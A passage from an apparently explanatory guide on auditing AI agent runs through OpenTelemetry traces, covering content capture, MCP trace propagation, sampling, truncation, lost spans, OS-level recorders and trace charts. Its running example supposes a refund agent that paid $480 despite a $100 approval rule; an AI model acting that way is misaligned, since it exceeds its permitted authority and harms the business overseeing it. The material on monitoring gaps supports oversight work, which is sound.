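Content capture also helps connect the spans. When a model's output includes a tool call, the output message contains an identifier for that call, and the tool's span should have the same identifier. In the example, "call_3" would appear in chat 3's output and on the issue_refund span, showing that the refund call came from chat 3. Without content capture, chat 3's span does not contain the identifier, and a reviewer has to match the two spans by time. That is easy here because the agent makes one call at a time. If a model's output included two refund calls, the times might not show which call led to which payment.

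Captured text is repetitive because the input to each model call normally includes the conversation so far. The customer's message would appear in the input of all four chat spans. The list of orders would appear on the get_orders span and again in the input of chats 2, 3 and 4. Chat 4's input and output together would contain almost the full text of the run, so that span is a good place to start reading. Some text may be missing, however, because an agent may shorten its history to save space, and OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to filter or cut messages before recording them.

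Size is one of the reasons OpenTelemetry gives for leaving content out by default. The text may exceed the limits that a tracing system sets on attribute values, and it costs money to store. It is also sensitive, and a company may need to give different people access to customers' messages than to timing data. OpenTelemetry describes three patterns:

- Record no content. This is the default.
- Record content on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this best for systems that are not yet in production, or where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules that apply.
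- Store content elsewhere and put a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

The external-storage pattern is the most promising for review because a company can restrict access to the text more tightly than access to the timings. But OpenTelemetry's document lists a common format for references to the stored text as still to do, so a reviewer who opens a trace in a different tool may find references that the tool cannot follow. Another advantage over recording text on spans is that the text may survive even when the trace does not, because OpenTelemetry advises libraries to run the upload code whether or not sampling keeps the span.

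Even with content capture on, a retrieval span can lack the text of the documents found. OpenTelemetry asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the span for the shop's policy search recorded only these two fields, a reviewer would learn which policy document the search had returned, but would have to find the version that was current that day to read the $100 rule.

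### Joining a tool server's spans to the trace

So far the refund tool has been a single span lasting 0.12 seconds. Suppose the shop's payments team runs it on a separate server, which the agent reaches through MCP. The server might look up the order, check for an approval and then send the payment. A reviewer would want those steps, particularly the approval check, in the same trace as the agent's own steps.

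Dapper and Zipkin solved this problem for web services by sending identifiers with each call. MCP messages, however, do not always travel over the web. An MCP server can be a program on the same machine that exchanges text with the agent directly, without web headers to hold the identifiers. The identifiers therefore go inside the message itself, in a field called `_meta`. The monitoring company OpenObserve explains that this method works for both local and remote servers.

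The Model Context Protocol project documents this arrangement and reserves three keys in `_meta` for it, with names taken from W3C Trace Context and a related W3C standard. The most important, `traceparent`, holds the identifiers. `tracestate` carries extra data for particular tracing tools, and `baggage` carries extra data for the application. Keys in `_meta` normally need a domain name as a prefix, but the project exempted these three so that existing software would keep working.

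An example `traceparent` value in the Model Context Protocol documentation has four parts separated by hyphens. The first part, "00", is the format version. The second identifies the trace with 32 hexadecimal digits, and the third identifies the calling span with 16. The last part, "01", indicates that the caller is recording the trace.

In the refund run, the agent's program would put these identifiers into the message that calls issue_refund. The payments server's span could then appear under the agent's span in the same trace, with the lookup, approval check and payment as its child spans.

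MCP spans have their own attributes, including `mcp.method.name` for the type of request. For the tool's name, they use `gen_ai.tool.name` from the general conventions. OpenObserve warns developers against using `mcp.tool.name`, a plausible name that is not in the conventions.

This only works if both sides take part, and libraries differ in how much they do. Docker's Go package for MCP, documented on pkg.go.dev (2026), creates the spans and passes the identifiers along, so a request and its handling form a single trace. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's official Ruby library delivers the three values to the server unchanged but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, so the developer has to connect them to a tracing system. If the payments team did not do this, its server might record every step properly in a separate trace, and the agent's trace would not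 show that the other one existed.

According to OpenTelemetry, a tool call may also be recorded twice, once by the MCP instrumentation and once by the agent's framework. A reviewer who sees two spans for a refund should check their identifiers and times before concluding that the shop paid twice.

### Recording a verdict

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the `gen_ai.evaluation.result` event, which records the result of evaluating a model's output. Where possible, the event should have the evaluated span as its parent. If the span's identifier is unavailable, the event can include the identifier of the model's response instead.

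| Field | Requirement level | Possible value for chat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | Required | IntentResolution |
| Score | Conditionally required | 1.0 |
| Label | Conditionally required | Fail |
| Explanation | Recommended | The customer asked about order 5501, but the model chose order 5502 |
| Response identifier | Recommended when available | resp_2 |
| Error type | Required if the evaluation itself fails | None |

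The label clarifies the score, since a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, stresses that OpenTelemetry only stores the result of an evaluation. A person, a fixed rule or another model has to do the evaluation itself. The event has no standard field for recording which of these produced the result. A "pass" label from an experienced reviewer would look the same as one from an automatic check unless the name or explanation made the difference clear, or a developer added an attribute for it.

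Attaching a verdict to a span works well for a mistake made in one step, such as choosing the wrong order. The missing approval is harder to assign to one span. The model received the rule in chat 3 and issue_refund then paid the refund, so an evaluator could reasonably attach the verdict to chat 3, to issue_refund or to the whole run. Two evaluators who agreed about what went wrong might still attach their verdicts to different spans.

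### Versions and current status

OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024. Its early text, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, covered requests to models and treated each one as a client span. It allowed libraries to record prompts and answers by default, as long as users could turn this off. Under the later text, users have to turn recording on.

Up to version 1.36, libraries that captured content recorded each message as a separate event. Version 1.37 replaced those events with attributes such as `gen_ai.input.messages`, which lists messages in the order the model received them. A reviewer can therefore find the whole chat history that a model received at a given step in one attribute. Tool definitions have their own attribute, as do any system instructions supplied separately from that history.

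To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry told maintainers of libraries that used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep the old format by default. Users can switch to the new format by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. OpenTelemetry's Python libraries have another setting for capturing content, `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`, which appears in NewReleases' *opentelemetry-util-genai 0.1b0*. If a reviewer finds no `gen_ai.input.messages` on a span, the messages may still be in the older events.

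According to Greptime, by version 1.41 the conventions had gained the invoke_workflow span, separate client and internal forms of invoke_agent, and measurements for streamed answers. They had also gained an attribute that counts reasoning tokens, which OpenTelemetry defines as output tokens that a model uses for reasoning before it answers. A reviewer could see from this count that chat 2 involved a lot of reasoning, but not what the reasoning was.

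In 2026 the generative AI conventions moved to their own repository, which was created on 5 May according to Ecosyste.ms (2026), a catalogue of open-source software. OpenTelemetry then transferred the definitions there in version 1.42.0 of its main conventions, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers to the new location. Wang explains that the main repository marks the old definitions as deprecated only because they have moved, and that the move was meant to let the generative AI conventions change on their own schedule. The conventions have since gained operations for planning and for an agent's memory.

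When Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026, the conventions' status was still "Development" and there were no official releases. A "stable" status would mean that developers could rely on the names not changing. Business Tech Navigator reported that the working group had released a stable specification in the new repository, but OpenTelemetry's own pages do not support this. Before the move, they gave the status as "Development" and said that OpenTelemetry would update its transition plan before marking the conventions as stable. In May 2026, Greptime found no public timeline for that step.

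The core ideas have changed less than the details. Greptime considers the main concepts settled but warns that attribute names and structures may still change. Wang advises companies to treat the set of attributes they produce as a versioned interface and to test it against the tools they use. Reviewers should therefore check which version of the conventions a trace follows before searching it, especially when comparing runs recorded months apart.

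Keeping instrumentation up to date takes a lot of engineering time, and OpenTelemetry has begun using AI agents for some of the work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code that creates its spans. A program called Weaver checks the resulting data against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. Weaver's check can catch a misspelled attribute or a missing provider name, but it can't detect a tool call that produced no span.

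## Checking that a trace is complete before judging the run

A trace can follow every OpenTelemetry convention and still lack information a reviewer needs. In the refund run, part of the case against the agent is that it paid $480 without approval, based on the absence of an approval step in the trace. But a manager might have approved the refund through a tool that creates no spans, or the program might have lost the approval span before sending it. The reviewer can conclude that the agent skipped approval only after establishing that an approval would have appeared in the trace.

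| Check | Sign of a gap | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the text there, and is it whole? | Model spans have token counts but no messages, or the text ends in a truncation marker | Log events, external storage |
| 2. Did sampling discard traces? | Other records list runs that have no trace | The sampling settings |
| 3. Do the spans connect? | A parent identifier matches no span, or a model asked for a tool and no tool span follows | Other traces from the same session |
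| 4. Did the agent do anything that no instrumentation saw? | A payment, file or message exists without a span | The records of the affected system, operating-system recording |
| 5. Is the model's reasoning there? | The model used reasoning tokens but the trace has little or no reasoning text | Usually nowhere, so the review should say that the reasoning is missing |

The reviewer first checks that the text was captured, because it helps with the later checks. For example, a model's captured output lists the requested tool calls, so the reviewer can look for a span for each one.

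### Captured text and the privacy case against it

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how well language models can diagnose failures without the text. They planted a fault in each of 216 generated traces and asked five models to find the step where it began. With the full trace, the models chose the right step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. When they saw only metadata, or only fields with a direct OpenTelemetry equivalent, they still detected nearly every failure but found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. Detection was easy partly because each workflow ended with a check that reported the wrong result. The refund run has no such check, so a reviewer without the text might not notice the failure.

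A complete trace records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) examined 184 failures of multi-agent systems, using logs that held only the agents' outputs. In at least 21% of cases, developers could not reliably identify from those logs which step had caused the failure.

Leaving text out of traces protects people, including some who never used the agent. Anthropic warns that traces from Claude for Outlook can contain other people's emails, names and addresses, and sometimes their meeting titles. The add-in records a tool's input when the tool starts, so a trace can include a draft that the user never sent. A draft in a trace therefore doesn't prove that an email went out. Traces from coding agents can hold source code and passwords. Copying all this into a tracing system may expose it to engineers who have no access to the mailbox or database it came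 from. Dapper's designers left payloads out for this reason.

OpenTelemetry's three recording options strike different balances between privacy and review:

| Option | What the reviewer finds | Main problem for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Record no text (the default) | Names, timings and token counts | No way to check what the agent read or decided |
| Record text on the span | Messages, tool arguments and tool results | Size limits may cut the text, and anyone who can open the trace can read it |
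| Store text elsewhere, with a reference on the span | A reference to the stored text | The reviewer needs separate access, and the text may have a different deletion date from the trace |

Reviewers can use externally stored text only if the company gives them access and keeps the text for as long as it may need to investigate a run. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the code that uploads the text may change it, for instance to remove a card number, and any copy on the span should then contain the changed version. The reviewer should ask about such edits before assuming that the recorded text is exactly what the model read.

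If the spans have no text, the messages may be in log events, as in one version of OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*. Langfuse and LangSmith don't accept logs, so their users would need to look for the events in another system.

Content capture is also often a set of separate switches. Anthropic documents five main ones for Claude Code, all off by default:

| Setting | Text it adds | What is still missing |
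|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The user's prompts | Tool arguments and results |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The model's replies, in log events | Reasoning and tool calls |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Tool arguments | In the general record of a tool's input, the rest of any value over 512 characters |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | Results of the main tools, on the tool's span | Results of calls that raised an error, and images and PDFs that the agent read |
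| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | Whole requests to the model and its whole responses | Reasoning, and anything over the size limit |

A reviewer who finds prompts in a trace can't assume that someone also turned on the recording of tool results. Even with that setting on, Claude Code has recorded the results of MCP tools on spans only since version 2.1.283, so a trace from an earlier version would lack the result of a refund tool called through MCP.

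The add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook have different gaps. As of December 2026, Anthropic's documentation lists prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs among the text exported in the usual setups, but not Claude's replies. The traces also leave out multiple-choice clarifying questions and the user's answers. Suppose Claude asked "Order 5501 or 5502?" and the customer chose the wrong one. The trace would show Claude refunding the wrong order, but not that the customer had picked it.

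### Truncation and repeated history

Captured text may be cut off before the part that matters. By default, the Office add-ins cut each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters and add "…[truncated]" at the end. If the refund policy in the example were 6,000 characters long and the $100 rule came near the end, the search_policy span would not contain the rule. A reviewer who missed the marker might conclude that the model never saw it.

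Claude Code usually limits each attribute to 60 KB. When it cuts a tool's output, it adds one attribute that marks the cut and another that gives the original length. Raising the limit can cause data to be lost later. Anthropic warns that many tracing systems cut or drop attributes above their own size limits, and that a dropped span disappears from the audit trail.

The limits exist partly because traces of long runs repeat themselves. Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and each call's record includes the whole conversation so far. The first record holds 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. The total is:

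2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10,100,000 tokens

Only 200,000 of those tokens are distinct, so the trace stores the text about 50 times over. If each of n calls adds the same amount of text, the ratio of stored to distinct text is (n + 1) / 2, or only 2.5 for a run of four calls. At roughly four characters per token, the 100-call run takes up 40 megabytes to store 0.8 megabytes of distinct text.

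A 60 KB limit allows about 15,000 tokens. The conversation in this example would exceed that at the eighth call, and at the hundredth call the record would hold less than a tenth of what the model read. If the software cuts text from the end, it removes the newest messages first, and these often matter most for the next decision. Long runs, which are the hardest to review, are therefore also the most likely to have incomplete text.

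The missing messages may be recorded elsewhere in the trace, such as on a tool's own span. Claude Code can also write complete requests and responses to files and put each file's path in the log event. This avoids the truncation but not the repetition. A more detailed tracing mode avoids most of the repetition by recording the new messages sent with each request, but Anthropic advises against using it in production.

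### Sampling and the runs that leave no trace

Sampling usually removes whole traces, so a reviewer can't detect it by studying one that remains. Comparing the traces with another record can reveal it. If a shop's payment ledger lists 5,000 refunds by its agent in a month and the tracing system holds 50 traces with a refund, the shop is probably keeping about 1% of its traces.

Suppose the agent makes a certain bad decision in 10 of 100,000 runs, and the shop uses head sampling at 1%. Each bad run has a 99% chance of leaving no trace. The chance that all ten disappear is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the chance of keeping at least one is:

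1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

The shop would need to keep about 26% of its traces to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten. The chance that it has the trace for any one disputed refund is 1%.

The problem is worse when a conversation spans several traces. If the shop records a customer's three requests as separate traces and samples each one independently at 1%, the chance of keeping all three is one in a million. A reviewer who has the refund's trace would have a 1% chance of also having the earlier trace in which the customer explained the double charge. The shop can avoid this by making one sampling decision for the whole session.

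Tail sampling can do better because it runs on the finished trace. Common rules keep traces that contain an error or took unusually long. Both rules could miss the refund run, because every call succeeded and 48 seconds may be normal for this agent. The faults that Zhu and Pu planted also cause no technical error. A component passes on a valid reference to the wrong record, and the next tool updates that record.

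| Tail-sampling rule | Would it keep the refund run? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep traces with an error | No | Span status |
| Keep runs longer than 60 seconds | No | Duration |
| Keep every trace with a call to issue_refund | Yes | Tool name |
| Keep refunds above $100 with no approval step | Yes | The amount, and a span for each approval |
| Keep traces that an evaluator has marked "fail" | Only if the evaluator spots the mistake before the sampler decides | A prompt and accurate evaluation |

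The rule based on the tool's name is the most practical because it works without captured text, but someone has to list in advance the tools that move money, delete data, send messages or change permissions. The rule is less helpful for a coding agent, which may do all of these things through a single shell tool. Keeping every trace with a shell command would mean keeping most of that agent's runs.

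A rule for finding errors can miss them if it checks the wrong spans. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's traces, only spans for model requests, tool executions and hooks can have an error status. The root span never does, so a rule that checked only root spans would miss every failed tool call. A refusal by the model also counts as a successful response, so a company that wants to review refusals would need a separate rule for them.

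For many agents, the simplest approach is to keep every trace but store less of the text. At Dapper's average of 426 bytes per span, 100,000 eight-span runs would take up about 340 megabytes. Agent spans probably carry more attributes than Dapper's did, but even ten times that amount would be modest for a company's tracing system. The text takes up most of the space, and the company can store it separately and delete it on a separate schedule.

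### Disconnected and lost spans

The next check is whether the spans form one tree, in which every span except the root should have a parent in the same trace. If a span is orphaned, meaning its parent identifier matches no span in the trace, the parent is missing or has not arrived yet. A broken link can also leave no orphan, for example when a tool server's steps end up in a separate trace.

Comparing model calls with tool calls can reveal such a break, even if the trace doesn't include the text of the messages. In the refund run, three of the four chat spans record a tool call as the reason the model stopped, and a tool span follows each of them. If chat 3 had stopped for a tool call and the next span were chat 4, the reviewer would know that at least one tool span was missing. There could be more, because one response can ask for several tools.

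Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several settings and features that can split a run's record:

- Some companies route model requests through a proxy, an intermediary server of their own. By default, Claude Code then stops passing trace identifiers to the model service, to MCP servers reached over the web and to shell commands. A developer can turn this back on.
- Shell commands don't inherit Claude Code's export settings. A command may therefore have the right trace identifiers but no destination for its spans.
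- If a hook postpones a tool call and the user resumes the session later, the tool's spans join the trace of the earlier turn. A reviewer who opens only the later trace will not find the call.

Whether a subagent missing from a trace indicates a fault depends on the product. LangSmith doesn't yet trace subagents on Managed Agents, so they are expected to be missing there. In the Claude Agent SDK, a subagent's spans should appear beneath the tool call that started it. If none appear, the spans may have been lost or the setup may be faulty.

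Programs can also lose spans on the way to storage. According to Anthropic, the SDK sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default. If something kills the process, any unsent spans are lost. Export errors stay hidden unless a developer asks to see them, so the agent can work normally while its traces fail to reach storage.

Suppose the shop's program sends finished spans every five seconds and crashes 44.5 seconds into the refund run. By the last batch, at 40 seconds, it has sent chat 1, get_orders, chat 2 and search_policy. Chat 3 and issue_refund finish at 44.0 and 44.12 seconds, so their spans are lost, and chat 4 and the root span never finish. The reviewer would see four orphaned spans in which the agent looks up the orders and the refund policy and then stops, even though the customer has received $480. The reviewer can tell that the trace is incomplete because the root span,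 which should finish last, is missing.

The reviewer should also check that a model call produced the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied the hand-crafted cases in Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems. In 45% of them, the model provider's content filter caused a crash, and the program running the agents then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer who treated that answer as an agent's decision would blame the wrong part of the system.

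### Actions that no instrumentation saw

A shell command can start other programs, change files and contact servers without creating a span for any of it. The trace may show only that the agent ran a script and that the script finished. To find out more, a reviewer can compare the trace with records kept by the systems the agent could affect, such as a payment ledger, a database log or a mailbox's sent folder. In the refund run, the ledger would confirm the $480 payment and show whether the agent made any others.

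Some actions leave no such record, and researchers have built tools that watch agents from the operating system. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the operating system's core when chosen events occur. Without changes to the agent's code, it reads the messages between the agent and the model where the machine encrypts or decrypts them. It also records the programs the agent starts, the files they open and the network connections they make. To match actions to messages, it tracks which program started which, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's response, and compares file names and commands with the response's text.

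That method loses track of delayed effects. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the system's scheduler, not the agent, starts the job, possibly hours after the agent's run has ended. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches a label for the model exchange to each file or connection the agent touches. Any program that later opens the file picks up the label. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks influence through files in a similar way, but without reading the model's messages. In a controlled test, it rebuilt a chain of events across several programs that was missing from the application's trace.

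Operating-system activity can also be recorded without eBPF. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) combines application traces with records of what the machine was doing. Its portable version takes regular snapshots of running programs and connections, and watches for file changes.

| System | Method | Measured slowdown | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | eBPF, linked to model messages | 0.4% to 4.9% | Effects outside the agent's own programs, or long after the response |
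| AgentLoupe | eBPF, with labels that spread through files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% | Its authors have not measured how often the labels are wrong or missing |
| Agent-Warden | eBPF, for programs and ordinary files | 0.2% to 3.5% | Does not record what the model was asked to do |
| ExecWeave, portable version | Regular snapshots | 62.3% to 408.8% | Can miss short-lived programs and connections |

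These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Bao and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5% for AgentSight on their own tasks, close to the original result. ExecWeave's largest slowdown was on a task that took 0.09 seconds without recording and 0.47 seconds with it, so start-up time probably explains much of the increase. But the longest test, which took about four seconds without recording, still slowed by 62.3%.

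Wong and Chen also measured how often the snapshots missed a program. They started short-lived programs at random moments, 30 times for each combination of settings.

| Typical lifetime of the program | Time between snapshots | Times detected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

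A program that ran for 120 milliseconds, the length of the issue_refund call, would fall between half-second snapshots about three-quarters of the time, so a missing event is weak evidence that nothing happened. A missed event can also lead to a false accusation. ExecWeave's optional matching step links a tool call to a program only when it finds exactly one candidate. If the snapshots missed the real program but caught a similar one, this step can link the call to the wrong program. ExecWeave labels these links as inferred, and a reviewer should treat them as leads to check.

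Recording on one machine also misses what happens on other machines. If the refund tool runs on the payments team's server, a recorder on the agent's machine could show that the agent contacted the server, but not whether the server checked for an approval. The payments team's records would be better evidence.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe also bring back the privacy problem, because they read prompts and responses directly and can capture text that the developer deliberately left out of the trace. A company that turned off content capture to protect customers would need to protect these recordings just as carefully.

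### Missing reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but the trace may contain all of it, a summary or none. Comparing the output token count with the visible text helps to tell which. In the refund run, chat 2 produced 610 output tokens, but its visible output was only one sentence and a short tool call, perhaps 60 tokens. The other 550 or so were probably reasoning that the trace doesn't show.

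If the trace has about 550 tokens of reasoning text, the reasoning is probably complete, and if it has only 80, the text is probably a summary. If it has none, the model provider or the tracing software has withheld the reasoning. The comparison is more reliable if the span has OpenTelemetry's separate count of reasoning tokens, `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`. Claude Code does not set the standard usage attributes, so a reviewer of its traces has to estimate the reasoning count from the total.

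Anthropic says Claude Code always removes the model's reasoning from its records of whole requests and responses, even when a company has turned on every other kind of content capture. The separate events for the model's replies also omit it.

Without the reasoning from chat 3, a reviewer can't tell whether the model overlooked the $100 rule or decided that it didn't apply. (Even complete reasoning text may not give the real cause of an action.) The captured input still shows that the model received the rule, and the tool call shows that it asked for the refund anyway.

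## Reading waterfalls, flame graphs and node graphs for time and structure

When a reviewer opens a trace in a viewing tool, the first chart to appear is usually a waterfall. *A Qualitative Interview Study of Distributed Tracing Visualisation* (Davidson, Wall and Mace, 2023) compared 14 tracing tools and found a waterfall in every one. Only five fully offered another way to view a single trace. For agent runs, the main alternatives are flame graphs and node graphs. A tool can draw all three charts from each span's name, identifiers, and start and end times.

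### Waterfalls

A waterfall has one row per span. The tool puts the root span in the top row and each span's children below it, usually in the order they started, and indents each name according to its depth in the tree. The left edge of a bar marks when the span started, and the bar's width shows how long it lasted. On a chart 1,200 pixels wide, a 48-second run gets 25 pixels per second. For the refund run, the chart would look like this:

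| Row | Indent | Left edge (pixels) | Width (pixels) | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 100% |
| chat 1 | 1 | 0 | 225 | 18.8% |
| get_orders | 1 | 225 | 30 | 2.5% |
| chat 2 | 1 | 255 | 350 | 29.2% |
| search_policy | 1 | 605 | 200 | 16.7% |
| chat 3 | 1 | 805 | 295 | 24.6% |
| issue_refund | 1 | 1,100 | 3 | 0.25% |
| chat 4 | 1 | 1,103 | 97 | 8.1% |

Only a step's horizontal position in a waterfall reliably shows when it happened. The rows here are also in time order because the agent did one thing after another. But if an agent starts two subagents at once, all of the first subagent's steps are listed above all of the second's, so a step can appear below one that happened later.

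Colour meanings differ between tools. OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* documents an agent trace viewer that colours agents blue, chat calls orange, tool calls purple and retrieval red. In Honeycomb's *Trace Waterfall*, red marks a span with an error. A red bar could therefore be a successful document search in OpenSearch and a failed call in Honeycomb.

The chart omits most of a span's content, so readers have to click on a row to see its attributes, including any captured text. They can also collapse a parent's row to hide its children, and in Honeycomb a small box beside the parent's name shows the number of children. Honeycomb also puts a condensed picture of the whole trace above the waterfall, but it covers only six levels of the tree. A subagent's tool call on the seventh level would be missing from the picture but would still appear in the waterfall.

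### Two charts called flame graphs

Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer, invented the flame graph while working on a performance problem in the MySQL database. He first tried recording every function call and drawing them along a time axis. This disturbed the program too much, and the chart was too dense to read when it covered several seconds. *Flame Graphs* describes how he solved the first problem by sampling. A profiler interrupts the program at a fixed rate, such as 99 times a second, and records the call stack, which lists the function that is running, the function that called it, and so on back to the start of the program.

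Gregg dropped the time axis from the flame graph because sampling leaves gaps, which lose the exact order of the calls. The graph merges all the samples instead. Each box is a function at a certain place in the stack. Its width shows the share of samples that contained it, and its vertical position shows its depth. The boxes run from left to right in alphabetical order so that identical ones sit together and can merge.

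If a tool applied these rules to the refund run, the four model calls would merge into one box, because they all have the same name under OpenTelemetry's conventions. That box would be 967 pixels wide, followed by boxes of 30, 3 and 200 pixels for get_orders, issue_refund and search_policy. A reader would see immediately that model calls took 81% of the run, but not that there were four of them or that the policy search came before the refund.

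Unlike Gregg's original flame graphs, those in most tracing tools keep real time on the horizontal axis and leave repeated calls as separate boxes. Gregg calls this a flame chart, a variant that first appeared in Google Chrome's developer tools, and notes that some tools mislabel it as a flame graph. Dash0, a monitoring company, advises readers to check the axis first, saying it shows frequency for a code profile and time for a distributed trace. That rule works for a single trace, but some tools merge thousands of traces into one flame graph of Gregg's original type.

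A trace flame graph is more compact than a waterfall. The refund run would need two rows instead of eight, with invoke_agent in one row and its seven children side by side in the other. But the labels have to fit inside the boxes, and the issue_refund box is only 3 pixels wide, too narrow for any label. A waterfall lists the names in their own column, so a reader going down the list would at least come across the refund. Parallel calls would also overlap if they shared a row in the flame graph, so the tool has to add rows for them, and a box's vertical position then no longer shows only its depth.

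### Node graphs

A node graph shows each span as a box and each parent-child relationship as an arrow. In OpenSearch's version, children sit below their parent, and spans at the same depth sit side by side. Each box has the span's name (cut at 37 characters), its type, a small bar showing its share of the total time, and a red "ERR" badge if it failed.

The main advantage of a node graph is that it makes branching easy to see. When one agent delegates work to three others, each with its own tools, the reader sees three branches and can follow each one down. In a waterfall, the same branches are blocks of indented rows that may be several screens apart.

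The node graph doesn't show start times. The bar in a box shows that a call was long, but not when it happened, whether it overlapped with another call, or whether there was a pause before it. For the refund run, the graph would be one box with an arrow to each of seven others. The arrows follow the parent identifiers, so none would connect get_orders to chat 2, even though chat 2 used the result of get_orders.

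Other tools draw one box per service or operation, not one per span. Such a graph could show the refund agent's model as a single box with arrows to three tools. It would summarize well what the agent can reach, but it would hide the number and order of the calls. In *A simple way to get more value from tracing*, Luu reports that engineers at Twitter needed a lot of background knowledge to use such a graph when it covered thousands of services. They had more success with a view that showed only the callers and callees of one chosen service.

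| View | Left to right | Size | Top to bottom | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | Time | Width is duration | Place in the tree | The shape of a large trace |
| Gregg's flame graph | Alphabetical order | Width is share of samples | Depth in the call stack | Order and number of calls |
| Trace flame graph | Time | Width is duration | Depth in the tree | Names of short calls |
| Node graph | No fixed meaning | Small bar for duration | Depth in the tree | Gaps, overlaps and order |

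### Time, overlap, retries and failures

To find where the time went, a reader can start with the widest bars that have no children. A parent's bar includes its children's time, so adding up every bar in the refund run would give 96 seconds for a run that took 48. A parent's own time is its duration minus the time its children cover, which is zero for invoke_agent.

If there is a gap when the parent is running but none of its children are, either the parent was doing something itself or the instrumentation missed a step. Eaton and colleagues describe how Google's tools deal with a similar mismatch. If a caller waits 20 milliseconds for a service that accounts for only 16, the tool adds a 4-millisecond entry called "unaccounted". Small amounts are normal because networks and queues take time, but a large one often means the call went to a slow service without tracing. In an agent run, it might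 be an unrecorded wait for human approval.

Calls ran in parallel if their bars overlap horizontally, though very small overlaps may come from clocks that disagree. *CRISP* (Zhang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2022) examined pairs of calls at Uber that had run one after the other and found that more than half appeared to overlap, by at most 1.7 milliseconds. An overlap that small is invisible at 25 pixels per second, so clock error of this size matters little when reading an agent run by eye, but it can mislead software that compares the timestamps.

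A retry usually appears as several neighbouring rows with the same name, where all but the last have an error. Rows can also share a name without being retries. The refund run has four rows called "chat", and each continues the conversation from the one before. The number of input tokens can help distinguish the two cases, because it normally rises as a conversation grows but stays the same when a program resends a request. Some client libraries retry within a single span, and then the only sign is an unusually long bar.

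VoltAgent's *Waterfall View*, the documentation for an agent-building tool, recommends tracing a failure by following the error badges and child spans to the first break. The first break is often below the highest row with an error. For example, if the payments server behind issue_refund fails to look up the order, that error makes issue_refund fail too, but issue_refund appears higher in the chart because it started first. It helps to compare the end times of the failed spans and begin with the earliest. In the refund run itself, every call succeeded, so this search would find nothing.

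### Finding the critical path

The critical path is the chain of work that determined the total duration. *Spanergy* (2026) gives a useful test: if any piece of work on the path had finished earlier, the whole request would have finished earlier by the same amount. Uber's CRISP tool finds the path by working backwards from the end:

1. Take the root span and find the child that finished last. That child is on the path.
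2. Go to the moment when that child started, and find the child that had finished most recently by then. It is on the path too. Skip any child that overlaps with the one already chosen.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no earlier children.
4. Assign the time between the chosen children to the parent.
5. Apply the same steps inside each chosen child.

The five-server request from the Dapper paper, with the illustrative times given earlier, shows how to find the critical path. Server A handles the request from 0 to 100 milliseconds. Its last child to finish is the call to C, which runs from 5 to 95. The call to B overlaps with C, so it is not on the path. Inside C, the last child to finish is the call to E, which runs from 10 to 90. The call to D overlaps with E, so it is not on the path either. The path is therefore A for 5 milliseconds, C for 5, E for 80, C for 5 and A for 5, which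 adds up to 100.

Work outside the path has slack, meaning it could take longer without delaying the reply. D finished at 25 milliseconds, so it could have taken 65 milliseconds longer without making C wait.

Slack also limits how much time an engineer can save by speeding up the critical path. If E took 10 milliseconds instead of 80, the total would fall by 65 milliseconds to 35, rather than by the full 70, because C would still have to wait for D until the 25-millisecond mark. D would then replace E on the critical path.

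Eaton and colleagues point out two further weaknesses. Work outside the path can slow down the work on it, for example by using up the processor, but the path would show only the work that was slowed. The path is also hard to define for services that send their answer in pieces. Google Search counts such a call as finished when the last piece arrives, which is misleading when the early pieces matter more. Chat 4 would have the same problem if the shop shows the model's answer as it is being written, since the customer could start reading before the 48 seconds are up.

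The slowest chain also doesn't necessarily use the most resources. *Spanergy* computes a second path by energy use, and in its example the two paths only partly overlap. To judge an agent's cost, a team would do better to add up token counts than to look at bar widths.

### The refund run as a performance problem

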